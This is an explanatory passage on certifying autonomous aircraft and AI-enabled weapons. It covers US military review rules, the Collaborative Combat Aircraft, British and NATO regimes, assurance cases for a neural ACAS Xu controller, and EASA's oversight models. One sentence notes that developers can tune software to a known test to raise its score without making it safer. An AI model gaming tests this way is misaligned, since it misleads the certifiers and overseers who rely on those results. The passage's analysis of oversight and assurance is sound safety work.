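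The memorandum's definition of robustness could make testing much harder, because it means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". In civil learning assurance, by contrast, the evidence covers only the operational design domain. Taken literally, the military definition would require testers to sample conditions that nobody had listed. A more practical reading is that the weapon should recognise unfamiliar conditions and stop safely, which testers can at least try to test.

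The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that forces depend on. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the dispute behind this. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it. A supplier often knows its model's weaknesses best, so if its limits on use no longer apply, the Pentagon has to find those weaknesses in its own tests.

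Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that accountability stays within the military chain of command rather than passing to outside regulators. The strength of the military's internal checks therefore matters more.

### The offices that check the evidence

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 so that someone outside the services would judge whether their weapons work. Under Directive 3000.09, DOT&E approves operational test plans for major programmes, evaluates whether the tests were rigorous, and decides which changes need more testing.

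In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). The Pentagon argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The services still conduct operational testing through their own test organisations, but the cut left fewer people to question those organisations' plans and results. According to the Arms Control Association, the 2026 budget request then proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

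Guidance on how to test is better developed. DoD Manual 5000.101 (December 2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a 2025 guidebook covers earlier developmental tests. These documents are useful to developers, but someone still has to check that programmes follow them.

A report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives reason for doubt. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, summarises its findings:

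- In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished.
- In February 2026, the division responsible for the plan had filled three of its ten posts.
- The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with this plan, so the unfinished tasks directly affect weapon approval. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the projects GAO surveyed included target recognition and ways to defeat camouflage, and that officials said projects did not always follow the guidelines closely. This is evidence of weak oversight, but it does not show that any particular weapon is unsafe.

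### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters and carry sensors or missiles. In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first versions. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on 31 October. Anduril said that even on this first flight, software handled the controls and followed a planned route while a person supervised, with nobody using a stick and throttle.

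The Air Force buys mission autonomy, the software that makes tactical decisions, separately from the aircraft. The two connect through a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had used this standard to put Collins Aerospace's mission software on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44A.

Separating mission software from flight-control software helps with approval in much the same way as run-time assurance. Mission software might command the aircraft to turn to a heading, climb or follow another jet. The flight-control software moves the control surfaces and limits any command that would overload the structure or stall the wing. If the mission software commands an 8 g turn and the limit is 6 g, the aircraft turns at 6 g. Airworthiness engineers can then concentrate on the flight-control software, which changes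 slowly, while mission developers release new versions often, as the X-62A's teams did with their learned agents.

The interface also reduces repeated work. Two aircraft and three mission programs make six combinations. If the interface works as intended, the Air Force can approve two sets of flight controls and test three mission programs, then check how each pair works together. Without the interface, it would have to treat each combination as a new aircraft.

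As in run-time assurance, engineers have to show that the mission software cannot disturb the software that protects the aircraft. The protective software also needs limits on position and separation, because some requests are dangerous even when they are within the aircraft's flight limits. For example, a gentle turn at a safe speed can take the aircraft into a crewed fighter's path.

Separation helps much less with weapon approval. The flight controls cannot detect whether the aircraft is tracking an enemy jet or an airliner, and attacking either may involve the same smooth manoeuvre. Evidence that the system can tell them apart has to come from tests of the sensors, the mission software and the people supervising them.

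Air Force officials have said that a person will decide whether a CCA uses lethal force. If an operator selects every target, the aircraft counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if it flies, navigates and positions itself for a shot by itself. An operator-supervised CCA that shot down missiles aimed at itself might also be exempt, because it would be defending an uncrewed vehicle. A mode meant to find and attack targets without an operator selecting them would normally require both senior approvals.

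The public evidence on the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) consists mainly of flight dates, photographs and statements by the Air Force and its suppliers. It shows that the aircraft fly and that mission software from other companies can direct them. It does not show failure rates, how often supervisors had to intervene, or how the software performs when an opponent jams the aircraft's radio link. Classified records may contain all of this, but an outside engineer cannot judge the CCA's safety from the public evidence.

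### Why military evidence is harder to get

An opponent tries to make combat differ from the tests, which undermines statistical limits on failure rates such as the rule of three. Suppose a target-recognition network fails on one of 200 camouflage patterns. Tests with randomly chosen patterns will show an error rate of about 0.5%. An opponent who finds the pattern that causes the failure can paint it on every vehicle, and the network will then be wrong almost every time.

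The remedy is to have part of the test team try to defeat the weapon. Adaptive stress testing can help, but it covers only the countermeasures built into the simulator, so it may miss one that an enemy invents.

Some conditions cannot be tested at full scale. A test team cannot jam satellite navigation across a populated region for a week or fire live missiles near crewed aircraft to see what the software attacks. Live weapons are also expensive. Even if a programme fires 20 missiles and all of them work, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 14%. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulation, and engineers have the least data for checking how well the simulator represents combat.

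Secrecy also weakens the evidence by limiting outside scrutiny. Civil engineers have found faults in ACAS X partly because outside researchers could examine prototypes and publish counterexamples. There are good reasons to restrict military test data, which may reveal a weapon's blind spots or what the United States knows about enemy radars. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon also discloses little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 or which weapons go through its review. Allies who fly beside these aircraft may have to accept assurances without being able to inspect the evidence.

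Mission software needs frequent updates because opponents adapt, but each update makes earlier results less relevant. Suppose 50 aircraft each fly five hours a week and receive new software every two weeks. Each version accumulates 500 flight hours before the next replaces it. Even if a version has no failures in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate of only about six per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence.

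The Pentagon expects software to change faster still. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. AI can write tests and rerun old ones as quickly as it writes code, so automated checks may keep up, but flights with real crews cannot speed up in the same way. A practical compromise is to test each update automatically, keep the safety limits in software that rarely changes, and repeat operational trials when the mission or the targets change.

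### Britain and NATO

Britain's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), is more independent of the people who buy and fly aircraft. It sets the rules, and the operator must keep a safety case, a structured argument that the aircraft is safe enough for its use. A named senior person must judge that the risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The government created the MAA after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the loss.

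*JSP 936*, the Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI, adds to this system. The ministry published the first part in November 2024. The rules cover AI across defence, from office software to weapons, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems. *JSP 936* requires teams to assess ethical risks, plan testing over the system's whole life and make named people responsible, including a Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major defence organisation. A British weapon also needs a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

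The British approach has the advantage of covering systems that the US directive leaves out, such as software that recommends targets but controls no weapon. The Minab strike, in which such software reportedly played a part, shows why these systems matter. But *JSP 936* does not solve the technical problem either. It requires a team to produce evidence that a network is reliable, but the team still has to find a method that works.

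NATO publishes common standards but does not certify its members' aircraft. The standards, which include STANAG 4671 on the airworthiness of larger fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft, make it easier for one country to accept another's evidence. In 2021 NATO members also agreed on principles for responsible AI, such as reliability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. These principles give allies a shared vocabulary. Each country still decides how much testing is enough, which could become a problem when one country's autonomous aircraft operate in another's airspace.

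### Faster fielding or fuller testing

The Trump administration argues for speed on the grounds that earlier governments "imposed undue bureaucracy" while rivals deployed autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. In its view, delay leaves American forces with worse equipment than their attackers. It also argues that precise AI-assisted operations can reduce harm to civilians.

The case for faster approval is clearest for drones, because cheap ones can already attack a base whose defences are still awaiting approval. In October 2026, a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). The corrected guidance issued in November aims to reform the lengthy approval processes for counter-drone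 weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

The Pentagon is also reorganising to move faster. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, said in its January AI strategy that it would rank a group of AI projects by "speed and impact". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command for uncrewed systems that should begin operating by October 2027.

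Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, argues that haste could harm the same forces. In a letter of 12 June 2026, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews risk friendly fire and civilian deaths. An accident could also lead an ally to withdraw permission for US bases or overflights. Enemies would then have a reason to cause one deliberately by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. He asked Hegseth:

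- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from AI targeting recommendations
- whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries would use such incidents to undermine US access to allied territory
- how it was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of enemy manipulation
- what safeguards protected civilians in host countries
- whether allies received briefings on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory
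- what staff worked on preventing civilian harm, including in the group developing autonomous warfare

He asked for answers by 26 June. He had received none when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he wrote, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, and no later reply appears to be public.

A defence official told NOTUS, in a general statement, that a human is always "in the loop for critical operational decisions", and attributed this to Directive 3000.09. The directive's 2023 text does not require this. It requires appropriate human judgement, and it expressly provides for weapons that select and engage targets with no further human action. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing when and where to activate such a weapon, without approving each attack.

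Members of both camps accept part of the other's argument. The Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be out of date within six months, which supports annual reviews regardless of one's view on testing. Horowitz was not very worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he would still like Congress to put human judgement over the use of force into law. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI".

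Daniels is right about many faults, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target also fails at its mission. The interests diverge when a weapon works well on most targets but occasionally kills the wrong people. Suppose drones kill one person a month at a base, and a new defence system would prevent half of those deaths. Six months of extra testing would then lead to three more deaths on average. If the untested system has a one-in-ten chance of shooting down a friendly helicopter with ten people on board, fielding it early would cause one death on average, which is better than waiting. If the chance is one in two, the average rises to five deaths and testing first is better. But nobody can tell which figure is closer without doing at least some of the testing.

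This is a reason to field the system in stages. The base could first use it only when no friendly aircraft are nearby, or require an operator to confirm each shot, and relax those limits as evidence accumulates. The base would get most of the protection early and leave the riskiest uses until last. The approach fails if commanders drop the limits under pressure or if nobody records the near misses.

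The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, addresses the second problem. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would write the existing review into law, set criteria for verification and testing, and require weapons to record how they selected targets. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such records would give testers better data than any simulator on how these weapons behave against a real opponent. The bill would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring the weapons work in realistic conditions, which will be difficult with half its former staff.

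## Certifying systems that decide without a pilot

Military approval makes a named official responsible for the remaining risk, while in civil flying much of that responsibility falls on the pilot. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and give them the final say over it. In an emergency, the pilot may break any flight rule as far as the situation requires. Engineers can therefore certify an aircraft without foreseeing everything that might happen to it, on the assumption that a trained person on board will deal with anything they did not foresee.

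In November 2010, an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 soon after take-off from Singapore. Debris damaged wiring and fuel lines, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the resulting messages. Some included procedures for moving fuel between tanks. Software that followed every displayed procedure would have tried to move the fuel, but the crew decided not to because they no longer trusted the fuel system. They landed safely with 469 people on board.

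Software that replaces the pilot needs explicit requirements for the judgement that human pilots are assumed to have. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues point out that designers expect pilots to behave professionally but never spell out what that means. For example, no rule tells pilots to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because a pilot would notice if one came off.

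### What Autoland already does

Autoland, a system from the avionics company Garmin, takes over from the pilot of a small aircraft in an emergency. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport by comparing factors such as runway length, weather, terrain and remaining fuel. It then flies there, radios its intentions to air traffic control, lands and brakes to a stop. The FAA first approved it in May 2020, for the Piper M600, a six-seat aeroplane. The citation for that year's Collier Trophy, a US aviation award, calls Autoland the first certified system of its kind, according to King Air Magazine.

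Autoland runs conventional software, so its developers could trace requirements to code and test the code in the usual way. The system decides which airport to use, but engineers listed the relevant factors in advance.

Pilots also rarely need the system, which helps. Suppose they become incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and Autoland fails in one use out of 1,000. Failed landings then cause one accident per billion hours, which meets the target for catastrophic failures. If Autoland made every landing on one-hour flights, it would cause one accident per 1,000 hours. But an unwanted takeover could happen on any flight, so the developer needs much stronger evidence against that failure. The pilot can also switch Autoland off.

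Garmin's Autoland system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure over Colorado. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports that the plane was carrying two pilots and no passengers, and that the pilots lost contact with air traffic control. According to FLYING's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, the system activated automatically, and the pilots, who were conscious, left it in control because the flying conditions were complex. The plane landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

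AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* initially attributed the landing to pilot incapacitation, which the operator later denied. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, quotes the operator praising the pilots' "exceptional judgment". The landing shows the system can work in a real emergency, but two people were watching and could have intervened. One success is also weak statistical evidence, because a system that failed nine times in ten would still have a 10% chance of succeeding on its first use.

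### Extending today's process standards

The most cautious way to go beyond Autoland is to keep the current method and write new standards for what it does not cover, as the committee behind ARP6983 is doing for machine learning. Applicants then know what to produce, auditors know what to check, and companies with similar products face similar demands. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, observe that such checklists work well where experts agree on both the objectives and how to achieve them.

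Experts have not agreed on how to certify a system's judgement. Fisher and colleagues explain that certification often assumes that a system's hazards are finite, can be identified beforehand and will not change during its life. Airliners carry pilots partly because that assumption sometimes fails. A committee could require software to handle unforeseen emergencies, but it could not list the tests that would show compliance.

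### Judging the product by three properties

The Overarching Properties replace a list of activities with three statements about the finished product. An international group of experts developed them after meetings sponsored by the FAA:

- Intent: the written requirements are correct and complete compared with what people need from the system, including the needs that the safety assessment identifies.
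- Correctness: the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

The touchdown logic of the A320 at Warsaw had correctness but lacked intent.

The properties do not depend on a particular technology, and they can show where evidence is missing. Daw and Holloway describe a study of a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. The researchers established innocuity but could not fully establish intent or correctness, because of doubts about how well their data represented real use. That result is useful for a monitor whose errors do little harm, but it would not be enough for software that flies the aircraft, where failing to perform the intended function is also dangerous.

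A developer replacing the pilot's judgement must write down what good judgement requires before anyone can assess intent. Innocuity may be harder still to show for a large network, because nobody can pick out the parts that the requirements do not call for. Wasson and Holloway (2022), in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, report that the field had few ideas about how to show that a learned system has no unintended behaviour.

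The properties also do not specify how much evidence is enough, so two competent reviewers could reach opposite decisions. Daw and Holloway write that projects are using the properties successfully, but their AI examples are case studies, not approvals. Holloway says in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* that the document defining them is not official guidance.

### Arguing an assurance case

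An assurance case is a structured argument like the safety case that British military operators must keep. The three properties can serve as its main claims. An applicant who uses an assurance case instead of following a standard has to justify the objectives as well as show that the system meets them.

Assurance arguments suit new technology. Varchev, Staudacher and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, note that standards rely on expert agreement about best practice, which is difficult to reach for machine learning. Aviation has experience with such arguments. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Post-implementation Safety Case* (2011), for example, covers the collision-avoidance equipment already in European airspace. ONERA's *Φlog patterns* offer applicants argument templates for multi-core processors, which ONERA aims to have authorities validate in advance.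 For learned components, Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) set out a general method in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*.

A well-written argument can persuade people of something false, as the Nimrod's safety case did. This is more likely with large arguments because, in Wasson and Holloway's experience, people lose track of the reasoning after some tens of steps, or perhaps a few hundred if the argument is carefully managed. An authority also needs reviewers who understand both the technology and the logic, and who have time to look for what the applicant left out.

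### Examining software like a pilot

Pilots do not have to prove that they will handle every emergency. They pass written and practical tests, and authorities then trust them with situations that the tests did not include. Fisher and colleagues propose using pilot licensing as a source of requirements for software, because it records what experts already consider necessary:

1. List what the licence tests, such as physical skill, knowledge of procedures and knowledge of the law.
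2. List what examiners assume without testing, such as common sense and a wish to stay alive.
3. Identify the laws that apply and the situations that justify breaking them.
4. Check whether the cockpit itself assumes a human operator, for example by limiting how fast someone can press its buttons.

Each item then needs a test that suits software. A written exam is a poor choice because software could store the answers without being able to apply them. Examiners can instead give it a notice of a closed runway and check whether it changes its plan. They can also leave out tests that do not apply, such as landing tests for software that flies only in cruise, and checks for human attitudes such as being too proud to take advice.

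Testing measures a system's behaviour directly, and examiners can test software in far more scenarios than a pilot. But they can infer less from each result. People who fly well in ordinary conditions usually share many other abilities, so examiners can learn a lot about a pilot from a few test flights. They can't assume the same of a neural network. If it passes 300 randomly chosen scenarios without a mistake, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, the upper limit given by the rule of three at 95% confidence. Every copy of the network also has the same weaknesses, whereas an airline's pilots have different ones.

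Examiners could learn more about an autonomous system by separating the kinds of decision it makes. Fisher and colleagues divide such a system into three layers. The reactions layer keeps the aircraft stable, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows explicit instructions such as the Rules of the Air. The principles layer decides what to do when the rules do not fit the situation. Engineers can analyse how the reactions layer controls motion and use model checking on the rules layer.

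Priorities in the principles layer can be checked if the software represents them explicitly, as with the ranked ethical principles described earlier. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is about to crash and can avoid a town only by entering a forbidden but unpopulated area. It should warn air traffic control and enter the area, so its software must rank the town's safety above the ban on entry.

This keeps most of the behaviour in layers that engineers know how to verify, but it does not solve the problem of recognising when the rules no longer fit. If the software misclassifies an unusual emergency as an ordinary one, it may never apply its principles, and a ranking covers only the considerations that someone thought to include. An examination is therefore better used as one source of evidence in an assurance case than as a replacement for the case.

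### Building a case for the hybrid ACAS Xu controller

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* presents parts of an assurance case for a controller that combines neural networks with stored table entries, an early form of the Safety Nets described above. The full case has 120 elements, but a simplified version needs only six steps:

1. Claim: the controller's horizontal advice is consistent with the ACAS Xu table.
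2. Assumptions: the aircraft have already lost vertical separation, and they fly at constant speeds of 438 and 414 ft/s.
3. Reasoning: authorities recognise the table as part of a standard, so a controller that agrees with it should be acceptable too.
4. Evidence about the networks: the box-by-box proofs described earlier show where the networks give only advice that the table also gives.
5. Evidence about the switch: where the proof fails, conventional software must detect that the aircraft is in that box and use the stored table entries.
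6. Evidence about the whole: simulated encounters compare the controller's behaviour with the table's.

The researchers also record a "defeater", a reason the conclusion might be false even if the evidence is sound. In this case, agreement with standardised data may not be enough to show that the system is safe.

The speed assumption is the weakest part of the argument. The researchers justify it by saying that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case, since slower aircraft receive similar advice. An assumption that only usually holds is a poor basis for a function whose failure could be catastrophic. Bak and Tran found that similar networks were safe at some speeds and caused collisions at others.

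Covering the table's full range of speeds would require about 36.8 million boxes, and the 304,000 in the proof are less than 1% of them. The slower solvers took 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network. At that rate, the full range would take eight to ten months on the same equipment. Modern verifiers are much faster, so a developer could probably verify the full range instead of relying on the assumption.

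The proof leaves another, less obvious gap in about 13% of the boxes, or some 40,000, where the table allows more than one piece of advice. If the table advises a left turn at one corner of a box and a right turn at another, the proof accepts either turn anywhere inside. The controller could then give advice that the table would not give at that exact point, or change its advice as the aircraft crosses the box. Closing this gap requires a closed-loop proof, which the researchers planned as later work, along with tests on an avionics computer.

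Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, match arguments of this kind to the draft industry standard and warn that parts may have to change once the standard is final. Christensen and colleagues note that the developers did not release the software behind the argument, so outside reviewers cannot repeat its proofs.

### Arguments that go in circles

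The simulations in step 6 compare the controller with the table and can reveal differences in how the two behave over a whole encounter. A careless reviewer could mistake them for evidence that the table's advice is safe. An applicant who offers them as such is arguing in a circle, because the simulations use the table as the standard of safety. Independent evidence would need a different measure, such as how often aircraft come too close with and without the controller.

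Some circular arguments are easier to spot. Consider three statements:

- The controller is safe because it passed all its safety tests.
- The safety tests are adequate because they cover every dangerous situation.
- The list of dangerous situations is complete because the controller is safe in all the others.

Each statement sounds reasonable by itself, but the third relies on the first. Reviewers can find the loop by drawing arrows from each statement to those it relies on, as engineers do to find circular rules in a rule base.

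In Wasson and Holloway's review method, a reviewer takes each step of an argument separately and asks whether its premises are believable and relevant, and whether the reasoning connects them to the conclusion. The reviewer then checks that every path through the argument ends in something people have good reason to believe, such as a test report or an accepted fact. A path that loops back on itself fails this check because it never reaches such an end.

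A safety argument can be circular without an obvious loop if it rewords its conclusion and presents it as evidence. "The system is acceptably safe because its hazards are adequately controlled" adds almost nothing unless the next step specifies the hazards and the controls. If the applicant cannot name a result that would have made them withdraw the claim, the supposed evidence is probably the conclusion in other words.

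Wasson and Holloway also warn about arguments that list dozens of documents under a single claim without explaining how the documents support it. They call such an argument an "uninterrogated graphical checklist".

### What an update undoes

Civil aviation rules classify design changes as minor or major, and developers analyse what each software change could affect. In hand-written code, they can often show that changing one function does not affect the others, but they cannot assume that retraining a neural network changes only the intended behaviour, even if few of its weights change.

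An assurance case helps because it shows which claims depend on the changed part. For the hybrid controller, the consequences would be roughly as follows:

| Change | What the team must redo | What it can normally keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Box proofs, stored corrections, simulations, tests on the aircraft's computer | Validation of the table, tests of unchanged switching code |
| New avionics computer | Timing and integration tests, and a check for differences in rounding | Validation of the table, and proofs with enough margin for the new rounding |
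| Wider range of speeds | Safety assessment, operating conditions, new box proofs, stored corrections, simulations | Proofs for the old range, if the network is unchanged |
| New version of the table | Validation, training, box proofs, stored corrections, simulations | Tests of unchanged switching code |

Much of the work of verifying a changed system can be automated. Fisher and colleagues explain that a theorem prover can sometimes replay an old proof on a new version, so people need to help only where a step no longer follows. The team still has to check that the theorem describes the changed system.

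If autonomous systems were licensed by examination, a retrained network would in effect be a new candidate, whereas a pilot keeps the same licence while gaining experience. Repeating a simulated examination takes few resources, but examiners would need new scenarios each time, because developers can tune their software to a known test and raise its score without making it safer.

### EASA's remote and delegated overseers

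At EASA's level 3, the system has full authority to decide and act, but the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 offers two ways to reconcile the system's authority with this requirement. Under remote oversight, a person at another location intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful human.

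Remote oversight preserves human judgement only if the system detects when it needs human intervention. If it misclassifies an emergency, it may never alert the remote operator. The alerting function can therefore need as much assurance as the controller.

The supervisor must also be free to respond. Suppose each aircraft raises an alert once every ten hours, and each alert takes ten minutes to resolve. A person supervising ten aircraft is busy for ten minutes in every hour, so a new alert has about a one-in-six chance of waiting. With 30 aircraft, the chance is at least one in two. These figures assume alerts are independent, but a storm or a failed radio link could affect every aircraft at once. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

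Software that oversees an autonomous system may raise the same verification problem as the system itself, depending on what it has to check. If it only checks whether there is enough fuel left to reach the destination, it can be conventional software, which engineers can verify like any other run-time monitor. Checking a plan is often easier than making one, so a simple overseer can catch some of a complicated controller's errors.

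A simple overseer does not replace the pilot's judgement. To recognise that the A380's fuel instructions no longer made sense, an overseer would have needed a broad understanding of the damage. That would probably require learning or an extensive knowledge base, and an authority would then face the same question about the overseer as about the controller. Adding a third system to watch the overseer would raise that question again.

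Two complex systems may still be safer than one if they fail in different situations. The developer would have to show that they do, which is less likely if both were trained on similar data. The most practical delegated overseer is therefore a limited one that detects defined dangers and starts a simple response, such as landing at the nearest suitable airport. The safety assessment should list the remaining dangers as unmonitored risks.

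The proposal is only draft guidance, so it does not yet give applicants a route to approval. The conference paper also does not settle who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, and suggests that authorities ask applicants this question.

### Pilotless aircraft seeking approval

A type certificate is an authority's approval of an aircraft design. By the end of 2025, several civil projects without a pilot on board had one or were working towards it:

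| Aircraft | Use and human role | Progress by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matternet M2 | Small US delivery drone with a remote operator | FAA type certificate in September 2022 |
| EHang EH216-S | Chinese air taxi for two passengers, monitored from the ground | Chinese type certificate in October 2023, production approval in April 2024, first operators approved in March 2025 |
| Reliable Robotics' Cessna 208B | US cargo aeroplane with a remote pilot | FAA accepted the certification plan in 2023, and the aircraft flew with nobody on board that November |
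| Wisk Generation 6 | US air taxi for four passengers, supervised from the ground | First flight in December 2025, with FAA certification still to come |

The projects that got furthest leave relatively little to judgement. The M2 is so small that a crash would usually do limited harm, which let the FAA rely heavily on test flights. The EH216-S flies short routes that people plan in advance, and its passengers have no flight controls. Reliable Robotics, like Garmin, chose conventional automation and designed its certification plan around existing rules.

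Large airliners are much further from flying without a pilot. In 2025, after a research project on cruising with only one pilot at the controls, EASA concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two. Removing both pilots would require far more evidence.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed making the operating company, instead of an individual pilot, responsible for the safety of drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The company's staff would oversee flights without needing pilot licences. The proposal covers drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds but does not cover carrying passengers, so it does not settle who would be responsible for the decisions of a pilotless air taxi.
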